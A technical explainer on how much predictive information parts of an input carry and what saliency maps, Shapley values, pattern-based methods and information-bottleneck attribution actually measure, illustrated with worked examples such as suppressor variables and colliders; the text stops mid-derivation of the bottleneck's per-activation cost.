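# Which parts of an input carry predictive information, and when a highlighted region can be trusted

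## What does it mean for part of an input to carry predictive information?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "horse", to an input, such as a photograph, usually with a probability. Most current image classifiers are neural networks with weights, often many millions of them, learned from labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights why a network gave a particular answer, so researchers have built methods that try to identify the part of the input behind it, such as certain pixels of a photograph, words of a sentence or columns of a medical record. Some of these methods compute a picture from a trained network. Others build a bottleneck or a selecting network into the system so that only part of the input gets through. All of them can produce a highlighted region, and anyone looking at it wants to know whether it contains information relevant to the prediction.

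Suppose a network sorts photographs into "horse" and "no horse", and one photograph, 200 pixels wide and 200 high, shows a horse in a field with a photographer's watermark in one corner. Each of the 40,000 pixels is a feature, meaning one element of the input. An attribution map gives every feature a score that is supposed to show its importance for the prediction. When the map is laid over the photograph in colour, it is called a heat map. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe scoring features this way as the predominant approach in explainable AI. A mask is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one per feature, giving the share of each feature to keep. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) train a network to produce such masks and compute each masked feature as m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where x is the original value and x̂ is a stand-in. The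 pixel is unchanged when m = 1, replaced by the stand-in when m = 0, and a mix of 30% original and 70% stand-in when m = 0.3.

Suppose a heat map highlights a horse's legs and a watermark in a photo. Whether either region is informative depends on how we measure information and what that information is supposed to be about.

### Information in bits

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a label Y is H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), and Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, offer a reading of it as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because a guess of "heads" is already right more often than not. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

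Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable, Y, once another, X, is known: I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Timme and Lapish's tutorial gives the example of two linked coins. They both land heads 40% of the time, both land tails 40%, and land in each of the two mismatched ways 10%. Here the first coin is the label, Y, and the second is the feature, X. Each coin is fair on its own, so the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The label matches the feature with probability 0.8, so knowing the feature leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The feature therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the label.

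The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q). Going from the 50:50 forecast to the 80:20 forecast gives 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits. (Swapping P and Q gives 0.32, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.) This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the average divergence between the forecast with the feature and the forecast without it. *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* (Mielniczuk, 2022) describes it equivalently as the divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

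The number of bits an input carries about the label also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Mielniczuk uses Fano's inequality to show that, with g classes, the error rate is at least (H(Y) − I(X;Y) − 1)/log₂(g − 1). With ten equally common classes, the label has 3.32 bits of entropy. If the visible part of an image carries 1 bit about the label, any classifier that sees only that part has an error rate of at least about 42%.

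These are averages over a whole dataset, whereas a heat map concerns one photograph. The single-case version is the pointwise mutual information, log₂ p(y|x)/p(y). For the linked coins, it is +0.68 bits when the two match and −1.32 bits when they do not, and the weighted average is again 0.28 bits. So a feature that helps prediction on average can lower the probability of the correct label for the image being inspected.

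### The label, or the model's output?

The literature often conflates what a feature reveals about the true label with what it reveals about the output of one particular model. The first is a fact about the data and would hold even if nobody had trained a model.

Part of an input can carry information about the label without carrying any about the model's output, and vice versa. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, feature A is a copy of the label, and feature B is an independent fair coin flip. A badly trained model outputs the value of B. Then A carries 1 bit about the label and 0 bits about the output, while B carries 0 bits about the label and 1 bit about the output. A map that highlights B describes the model correctly, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it to show which feature predicts the label.

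The answers agree only if the model is very good. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a prediction by removing features, gives the conditions. Here x_S denotes the features in a subset S, and the other features are removed by averaging the model's output over the values they plausibly take given x_S. If the model is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probabilities p(y|x), the average loss against the true labels tracks I(Y;X_S). The average loss against the model's own full-input output tracks the information that X_S carries about that output, even for a poor model. The two quantities are equal for an optimal model, but according to the survey, models are rarely optimal in practice.

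Some work also uses a hybrid of the two. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, distinguish "universal" predictive power, which is how much the best possible model could reduce its loss by using a set of features, from "model-based" predictive power, which is how much a given model reduces its loss by using them. Model-based predictive power depends on the model but still counts errors against the true label, so a feature that strongly drives wrong answers scores poorly.

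A feature can carry information about a model's output even if the model does not use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Body mass index received no credit under the version that breaks the correlations between features, but some under the version that preserves them, because it is correlated with features the model does receive and so helps predict the model's output.

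Which version is better depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues tested both on two tasks. People refused a loan need an explanation of the model itself. In a simulation on peer-to-peer lending data, resetting features in the order given by the correlation-breaking version lowered the predicted risk of default far more than using the other version's order. In biology, the model is only a means of finding which genes matter. When the team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the correlation-respecting version recovered more of the 40.

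### Information that a model cannot use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is a problem with the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

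Their remedy is to fix a family V of allowed predictors, say all linear models, or all networks of one architecture. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can reach without X. The predictive V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must contain predictors that ignore the input, which guarantees that the quantity is never negative. The definition gives mutual information when V contains every possible function, and R² times the variance of the target when V contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian spread.

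Processing an image cannot raise the Shannon mutual information between its pixels and its label, but it can raise the usable information, as decryption does for the cipher. Xu and colleagues see this as a justification for learned features, which let a simple final layer make predictions it could not make from raw pixels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap inside a network, where a layer may encode the label in such a tangled form that total information is high but usable information is low. A dark patch on a small network's map is therefore weak evidence that the patch contains no information about the label, because a larger network might be able to use what is there.

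Shannon information is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, and one popular estimator cannot return a value above the logarithm of the batch size. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink as data accumulates, provided the predictor family V is not too complex. A reported figure for the "information" in a region of a 40,000-pixel image nearly always comes from a trained predictor, so it is safest to read it as the amount that kind of predictor extracted.

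### Two criteria for an informative feature

Suppose the target is settled: the true label. There are still two standard ways to decide whether a single feature counts as informative.

The first is association. A feature carries predictive information in this sense if, taken alone, it depends statistically on the label (I(Y;X_j) > 0). Haufe and colleagues require that any feature an explanation method marks as important be associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement is too strict.

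In the second sense, a feature carries predictive information if it belongs to a smallest sufficient subset. For each input x, Ellinson and colleagues look for the smallest set of features S with p(y | x_S) = p(y | x), meaning that the selected features give the same forecast as the full input. This set can differ between inputs. In their café example, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. Temperature belongs to the set every day because it determines which sales matter. Since a trained network can't be expected to achieve exact equality, they minimise the divergence between the two forecasts plus a penalty on the size of the set. Mielniczuk studies the equivalent for a whole dataset, a minimal set of features that retains all the mutual information with the label.

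*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with a panel of biomarkers. The doctor might want to know which markers are associated with the disease, or whether the clinic can drop one blood test without losing accuracy, which depends on what that marker adds to the others.

Two examples with binary features show how much the criteria can differ. In the first, the features are two fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (exclusive-or). In the second, Y is a fair coin toss and both features are copies of it.

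| | Exclusive-or of two coins | Two copies of Y |
|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second feature alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second feature, given the first | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Smallest sufficient subset | both features | either one |
| Shapley share of each feature | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Under exclusive-or, neither coin meets the association criterion, although together they determine the label completely. The subset criterion includes both. The best logistic regression on the two raw coins does no better than chance, so even the pair carries 0 usable bits for that family of models. With the two copies, both features meet the association criterion, but the subset criterion includes only one, and the data don't determine which.

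Common importance scores have the same blind spots. Leaving out one feature at a time makes two identical features both seem uninformative, as Covert and colleagues point out for perfectly correlated features, and testing features singly undervalues those that are informative in combination. Covert and colleagues propose a Shapley average of the information a feature adds to every possible subset of the others, which avoids both errors. But as the last row of the table shows, this score gives each feature half a bit whether the two duplicate each other or are informative only together, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

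The arbitrary choice among duplicates matters for images because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-copies of each other. *Explaining by Removing* warns that feature-selection methods are liable to keep one member of a correlated group, which may mislead users. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* discusses the same problem in genetics, where several different sets of genes can predict a trait equally well, with no redundant gene in any set. Mielniczuk gives conditions under which the minimal set is unique for a two-class label, the main one being that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. A little noise in one copy is also enough to break the tie. Ewald and colleagues note that if Y equals the first feature exactly and the second is the first plus a little noise, the second is associated with Y but adds nothing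 once the first is known. Even so, a selector trained on finite data may have very little basis for choosing between near-copies, and the pixels it does not highlight can be almost as informative as those it does.

### What a highlighted region may reflect

An importance score need not measure any of the quantities above. The documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for the statistical language R, cautions that such scores measure a model's reliance on a feature under one particular way of disturbing it, and that this is not equivalent to statistical dependence. A bright patch on a heat map can therefore have several origins:

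- Signal: the patch is informative about the label, alone or together with other features, for a reason people accept, like the horse's legs.
- A shortcut: the patch predicts the label in this dataset, but not for the reason people want, as the watermark would if one photographer had taken most of the horse pictures.
- A suppressor: the patch is independent of the label, but the model uses it to cancel noise elsewhere, for example to correct for the lighting.
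- An artefact of the explanation method: the computation behind the map favours certain patterns; Haufe and colleagues report that many maps resemble the output of a simple edge detector.
- An artefact of the architecture: the way the network's layers connect produces the pattern, whatever weights training has given them.
- An artefact of the removal procedure: deleting or shuffling features creates inputs unlike any in training, and the score records the model's reaction to those.

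Ewald and colleagues give a small example of the last. Two features are exact copies of each other and carry no information about the label, and the model outputs the first minus the second. On real data the output is always 0, so the features carry no information about it either. Shuffling only the first feature stops the copies from canceling, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3 and gives the feature a high importance score.

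Counting how often the watermark appears in each class shows whether it carries information about the label on its own. If the two classes are equally common and the watermark is on 80% of the horse photographs and 20% of the others, it carries 0.28 bits about the label, the same as the linked coin. A map that highlights it may then be correct, and the training data needs fixing. If the watermark appears equally often in both classes, it carries no information about the label on its own. The map might then highlight it because it is a suppressor, because it is informative in combination with other features, because the model responds to an irrelevant patch, or because of an artefact. Counting watermarks can't distinguish between these explanations.

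## How do saliency maps differ from measures of information?

Mutual information is a property of the joint distribution of features and target. Computing it requires the frequency of every combination of feature values and target, but no model. Post hoc saliency methods take a trained model and one input, and turn the model's weights, activations or outputs into an attribution map. Many of them don't use the training data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that split one prediction into contributions from its features. They conclude that every such method rests on assumptions, because it depends on choices such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

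### What five common methods compute

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for one class, usually taken before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

The input gradient ∂f/∂x_j is the rate at which the class score f would rise if feature j, such as a pixel's brightness, increased slightly and every other feature stayed the same. It depends on the feature's units, so recording a length in millimetres instead of metres shrinks its gradient by a factor of 1,000 but leaves its mutual information with any target unchanged. The gradient also approaches zero where the output levels off. For example, a model with one feature x and output 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) has a gradient of 2.5 at x = 0 and about 0.0005 at x = 1, even though x completely determines the output at both points.

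Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline x′, often a black image:

e_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_j dt.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For each feature, it averages the slope of the model's output f with respect to that feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the change in output, in the output's units. A black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, even if its blackness is what distinguishes the classes.

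Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of grids A^k, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM gives grid k the weight a_k, the average of ∂f/∂A^k over all positions, where f is the class score. The map at position (u, v) is max(0, Σ_k a_k A^k_uv). This is a weighted activation, and it is high where patterns that tend to raise the class score are active. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the grid is only 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. A pattern could be equally active in every photograph in the dataset and still produce high values in the map, even though its activity carries 0 bits about the label because it never varies.

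Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and its input i has activation a_i and connection weight w_ij, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj] · R_j.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes a model's output score over the input pixels. It divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's sum, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from bias terms. In a single linear layer without a bias, the relevance of a feature is its weight times its value. Suppose two features are always equal and the model computes 5x₁ − 4x₂. The output always equals x₁, so either feature alone carries all the information about it, but LRP gives them relevances of 5x₁ and −4x₂. A second model that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂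 has the same output on every input that occurs, but its relevances are 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂.

The Shapley value of feature j, in a model with d features, is

e_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of other features and v(S) is the value of having only the features in S. It is an average marginal contribution, and its unit is whatever unit v has. With v(S) = I(Y;X_S), the Shapley values are in bits, which is the idea behind the information average that Covert and colleagues proposed. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, instead sets v(S) to the output that the model would give on average if only S were known. Its scores are then amounts of output, positive or negative.

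These differences show up in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### A feature with no information that improves the prediction

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a problem small enough to solve by hand. The true label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

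x₁ = z + n₁  and  x₂ = n₂.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, variances s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, and correlation c = 0.8. Only x₁ contains the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) suggests a real case with this structure, in which a model predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and also uses the signal from a probe in an unaffected region, which picks up the same noise.

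A linear model can subtract some multiple k of the second feature from the first:

x₁ − k·x₂ = z + (n₁ − k·n₂).

The label's contribution doesn't depend on k, so the best k minimizes the noise variance. The variance of n₁ − k·n₂ is s₁² − 2k·c·s₁s₂ + k²s₂², which is smallest at k = c·s₁/s₂ = 0.8 × 0.894/0.707 = 1.01. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1.01), and the noise variance falls from 0.8 to s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.288. Because the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance in both classes, no curved decision boundary can do better.

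A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the score is right with probability Φ(1/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the remaining noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With x₁ alone, σ = 0.894 and the accuracy is 86.8%. With both features, σ = 0.537 and the accuracy is 96.9%. With x₂ alone, the accuracy is 50%, because x₂ is noise independent of the label. By numerical integration, x₁ alone provides 0.56 bits of information about the label, x₂ alone provides 0, and the pair provides 0.88, so x₂ adds 0.32 bits once x₁ is known.

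So x₂ is a suppressor. It is also independent of the model's output, because the leftover noise n₁ − 1.01·n₂ is uncorrelated with n₂ and, for Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent. x₂ alone therefore can't predict the label or the model's output. Haufe and colleagues argue that cases like this make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They think suppressors are common. For example, blood pressure may indicate a disease while age does not, but baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for age.

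The table shows what several methods return for the optimal model x₁ − 1.01·x₂ at the input x₁ = 1.8, x₂ = 0.8, where the model outputs 0.99. The last two rows are averages over the whole dataset.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline 0) | 1.80 | −0.81 |
| LRP | 1.80 | −0.81 |
| SHAP, marginal | 1.80 | −0.81 |
| SHAP, conditional | 1.13 | −0.14 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.49 | +0.50 |
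| Rise in mean squared error when the feature is shuffled | 3.02 | 1.02 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1.29 | 0 |

Every row but the last gives x₂ some importance. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for LIME and partial dependence plots. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and here recovers the weights, and partial dependence plots average the output as one feature varies. The table omits Grad-CAM only because it needs convolutional layers.

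Trusting only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this problem. If the noise variance of x₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its optimal weight would be −2.26, and its gradient would be more than twice that of x₁ in magnitude, even though x₂ carries no information. Deleting features to check the map doesn't expose the problem either. Shuffling x₂ lowers this model's accuracy from 97% to 81%, below what x₁ achieves alone, because the model subtracts noise that no longer matches the noise in x₁.

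A few methods do return zero for x₂, and all of them account for correlations in the data: the covariance in the last row, the average output among real inputs that share a value of the feature, and a measure of how much that average varies. A Shapley value based on explained variance also gives zero, but only in a shortcut version that reuses one model's weights for every subset. With a new regression for each subset, x₁ alone explains 56% of the variance of the label, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain 78%, so x₂ receives half of the 22-point gain, or 11 percentage points. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, caution that this Shapley value is zero only for this example and this shortcut.

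### Conditional and marginal Shapley values

The two SHAP rows differ in how they fill in the missing features. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws them from the data without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

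In the example's marginal calculation, the average of x₂ is 0 whatever x₁ is, so bringing in x₂ = 0.8 lowers the expected output by 0.81, whether it comes first or second. In the conditional calculation, the order matters. If x₂ comes first, the expected output doesn't change, because the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 0.8 is 0.81, which cancels the 0.81 subtracted for x₂. If x₁ = 1.8 comes first, the expected value of x₂ is already 0.52 and the expected output is 1.27. Bringing in the actual value of x₂ then lowers the output by 0.28, to 0.99. The average of 0 and −0.28 is −0.14, so the conditional result for x₂ reflects only the part of its value that x₁ did not already predict.

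Both versions have drawbacks. Marginal sampling combines values that never occur together, so it evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. Conditional sampling requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is difficult. It can also credit a feature that the model never receives, as with body mass index in the mortality model of Chen and colleagues. They describe the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice between them as still under debate.

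The version that is true to the data can still assign importance to a feature with no information about the label, even when the calculation uses no model. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, which 15% of patients have. Suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is 99%. If the patient ate 100 units, breakfast explains the reading and the probability is below 0.1%. Shapley values computed from the true conditional probabilities therefore show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

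Statisticians call the glucose reading a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes. Fixing its value makes those causes dependent on each other, even if they were independent before. A Shapley value averages over contexts in which other features are known, so if the data contain a collider, some of those contexts will fix it.

### Should a map show a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues consider their statistical association property necessary, but not sufficient, for most of the uses people have in mind for saliency maps: checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on.

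Their strongest case concerns protected attributes. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and the hiring outcome, or subtracting the influence of sex from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. An auditor would want to respond to these in opposite ways, but the score is compatible with both. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly points out that a watermark acting purely as a suppressor can receive high importance without being a shortcut. Saliency maps are also a poor guide to interventions. In the two-feature example, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the model's score by 1.01 but does not change the true label, so following advice based on the map would change only the prediction.

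The opposing argument starts from the model and relies on sensitivity, one of the standard requirements in Sarpong and Commey's survey, under which a feature that changes the prediction must receive a non-zero score. The optimal model's prediction changes with x₂, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂, while the association property requires a score of zero. No method can satisfy both on this model. Someone who dropped x₂ because a map did not highlight it would lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation serves the developer, the regulator and the physician at once.

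The association property also rules out features that are informative only together, such as the two coins under exclusive-or. Martin and Haufe, who otherwise support the property, raise this objection and call single-feature importance insufficient. (Their printed example, the product of two 0/1 coin tosses, doesn't quite work, because each coin is associated with the product. It does work with the values −1 and +1, which make the product equivalent to exclusive-or.) This is a problem for using the property in scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues describe one hope of finding a disease that depends on an interaction among several unknown genes. If the interaction were pure, none of those genes would be associated with the disease on its own, and a method with the property would have to give each a score of zero.

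Much of the disagreement arises because there are two criteria for an informative feature. The feature x₂ is uninformative if the criterion is association, but indispensable if the criterion is membership in the smallest sufficient subset, because the forecast changes without it. Both criteria describe the data, and a map made from gradients or Shapley values measures neither. Requiring association is safer when readers will take a bright region to mean "this indicates the disease", as most people probably do. It is the wrong requirement for someone debugging the model's arithmetic.

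### Repairs based on patterns

In 2014, Haufe and a different group of colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models. They replace each weight, which indicates how to extract the signal from a feature, with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which indicates how strongly the signal is present in the feature. They call this covariance the pattern: a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)). In the example, a₁ = 1.8 − 1.01 × 0.506 = 1.29 and a₂ = 0.506 − 1.01 × 0.5 = 0. The suppressor's value is zero because the optimal weights have removed it from the output.

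Kindermans and colleagues (2018) extended this to deep networks with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both treat the input to each neuron as a signal plus a distractor, and estimate the signal from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output in the training data. A backward pass then distributes the score through the network. In this pass, PatternNet uses the patterns a in place of the weights w, and PatternAttribution uses the products w_j·a_j. For the two-feature problem the products are 1.29 and 0, so the repair works, as Wilming and colleagues confirm for the linear case.

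The evidence is less favorable for non-linear problems. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the two methods have shown weaknesses on image benchmarks with suppressors. A covariance computed over a whole dataset also does not capture some interactions, such as exclusive-or.

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, computes the pattern separately around each input. It first fits a linear stand-in for the model near the input, as LIME does, with weights w. It then applies the stand-in to real training examples, giving nearby ones more weight, and computes the covariance between each feature and the stand-in's output ỹ:

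a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

Gjølbye and colleagues use a test case with two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a shared disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁·s₂. The best model multiplies (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), and its local slopes are proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5 these are −0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the suppressor x₃ has the steepest slope. In their simulation, LIME, SHAP and the gradient all assigned x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

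Their proof that the score is exactly zero has a gap, because it uses the covariances of the whole population, whereas the method weights examples by their distance from the input. If the neighbourhood is very small, the weighted examples form a nearly round cloud in which the features are no longer correlated. The pattern then becomes proportional to the slopes again, and x₃ is scored as important again. The repair needs a neighbourhood small enough for a straight line to fit the model and large enough for the shared noise to be visible.

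PatternLocal also doesn't strictly satisfy the association property. In this test case, the label depends on the sign of a product, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of it, yet PatternLocal rightly gives them importance. The pattern is also based on covariance with the model's output, not the true label. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the output because covariance with the true label would describe the task and could miss what the model does. But if a model output the result of a coin flip unrelated to the label, the pattern would still be large for the coin flip. Haufe and colleagues accordingly claim the property for these methods only "under well-defined conditions".

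Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images of simple block shapes partly hidden by noise, where the informative pixels are known. They measured how far each map's importance lay from those pixels and how much of it fell outside them. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME, Integrated Gradients and other gradient-based methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes and correlated noise, it did no better than two edge filters that ignore the model, and sometimes did worse. In the examples shown of brain scans with artificial, soft-edged lesions, the edge filters failed, and PatternLocal's regions lined up better with the lesions than LIME's.

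The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the methods work, because the researchers tuned each one against the known answer on validation images, and no such answer is available for a real photograph. PatternLocal also assumes that a given pixel means roughly the same thing in different images, which is reasonable for standardised medical scans but much less so for everyday photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating the maps as suggestive.

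Martin and Haufe's repair, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley average, but when it computes the importance of one feature, it treats the others as set by an outside intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Forcing the glucose reading to 130 reveals nothing about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates score exactly zero, and the benefit of knowing about breakfast counts towards the glucose reading. In a second simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open causal or statistical path to the label always scores zero, and their method can still credit features that matter only in combination. The method requires a causal diagram of the data. An expert might draw one for a table of medical measurements, but images usually have none, because the same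 pixel can show a hoof in one photograph and the sky in another.

### Newer paths through the input

Other recent work tries to improve what the older methods compute, without addressing suppressors. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) start from a defect of Integrated Gradients that they call shadows. In a two-dimensional test, they kept the input fixed and moved a small bump in the model's output around a circle, always far from the input. The attribution jumped whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. Averaged over 100 real photographs, Integrated Gradients also accumulated most of its attribution early in the path, when the image was still far from the one being explained.

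The Reveal-IG method replaces the line of single images with a sequence of probability distributions. At the start, every pixel value is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean then moves in steps to the pixel's true value, while the standard deviation shrinks to a small value. At each step, the method averages the model's output over random draws and attributes the change in that average to the pixels. The scores add up to the total change in the average output, so the method keeps a form of completeness.

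Murphy and Shrestha evaluated Reveal-IG on 1,000 photographs with insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of attributed importance and track the model's output. When they ranked pixels by positive evidence for the class, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on ResNet-50, against 0.104 for the next best method. When they ranked pixels by the size of the score regardless of sign, it scored 0.196, against 0.199 for a method that gradually sharpens a blurred image. Another test measured how well the summed scores of a random set of pixels predicted the change in output when those pixels were removed. Reveal-IG did best, but it scored only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so even the best map is a poor guide to the effect of removing an arbitrary set of pixels. Results on tabular data were mixed, with SHAP often ahead. Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image instead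 of 0.165.

Reveal-IG's scores are shares of the model's average output and are not measured in bits, despite the word "information" in the paper's title. Its random draws treat pixels as independent, which Murphy and Shrestha list as a limitation. For a linear model, the average output depends only on the means of the inputs, so Reveal-IG reduces to weight times value, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of 0. On the two-feature problem, Reveal-IG gives x₂ a score of −0.81.

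## How does a bottleneck inside a network find the informative regions?

Saliency methods such as Integrated Gradients give scores in units of the model's output. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) proposed Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which gives scores in bits. IBA adds noise to the activations inside a trained network and searches for the most noise it can add while the network still gives a chosen answer. The paper's motivating example is a photograph of a locomotive in which a heat map highlights only the tracks. The network may recognise locomotives by their tracks, or the map may be wrong. Schulz and colleagues wanted a map that guarantees the network does not need the regions left dark.

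### Mixing noise into a hidden layer

IBA leaves the network's weights unchanged and works at one hidden layer. In ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues chose the output of the block called conv3, a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels, one per learned pattern. An image therefore produces k = 401,408 activations at this layer, written together as R. IBA mixes each of them with noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

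Here λ is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per activation, and ε is drawn from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that the activation has across many images. The documentation of *IBA.pytorch*, the software for the method, suggests using about 10,000 images to estimate μ and σ. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise of a typical size, which is closer to their usual input than a block of zeros would be. Values in between match the usual input less well, since the mixture at λ = 0.5 has only half the usual variance.

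The later layers compute class probabilities from Z, and IBA adjusts the mask to minimise

L = L_CE + β·L_I.

The cross-entropy L_CE = −ln p(y|Z) is small when the network gives the chosen class y a high probability. L_I is a penalty on the information that the mask lets through, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

L_I should be the mutual information I(R;Z), but computing it requires the distribution of Z over all possible images, P(Z), which is intractable. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is normal, with its own μ and σ, and independent of the others. The two are related by

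I(R;Z) = E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)),

where E is the average over images. A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only make the result too large. What remains is L_I, an upper bound on the information passed.

### What one activation costs

Once the activation's value r is known, Z is normal with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give the standard formula for the divergence of one normal distribution from another:

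ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]/(2σ₂²) − ½.

Here σ₁ = (1 − λ)σ, σ₂ = σ and μ₁ − μ₂ = λ(r − μ). If s = (r − μ)/σ is the distance of the activation from its mean in standard deviations, the cost is

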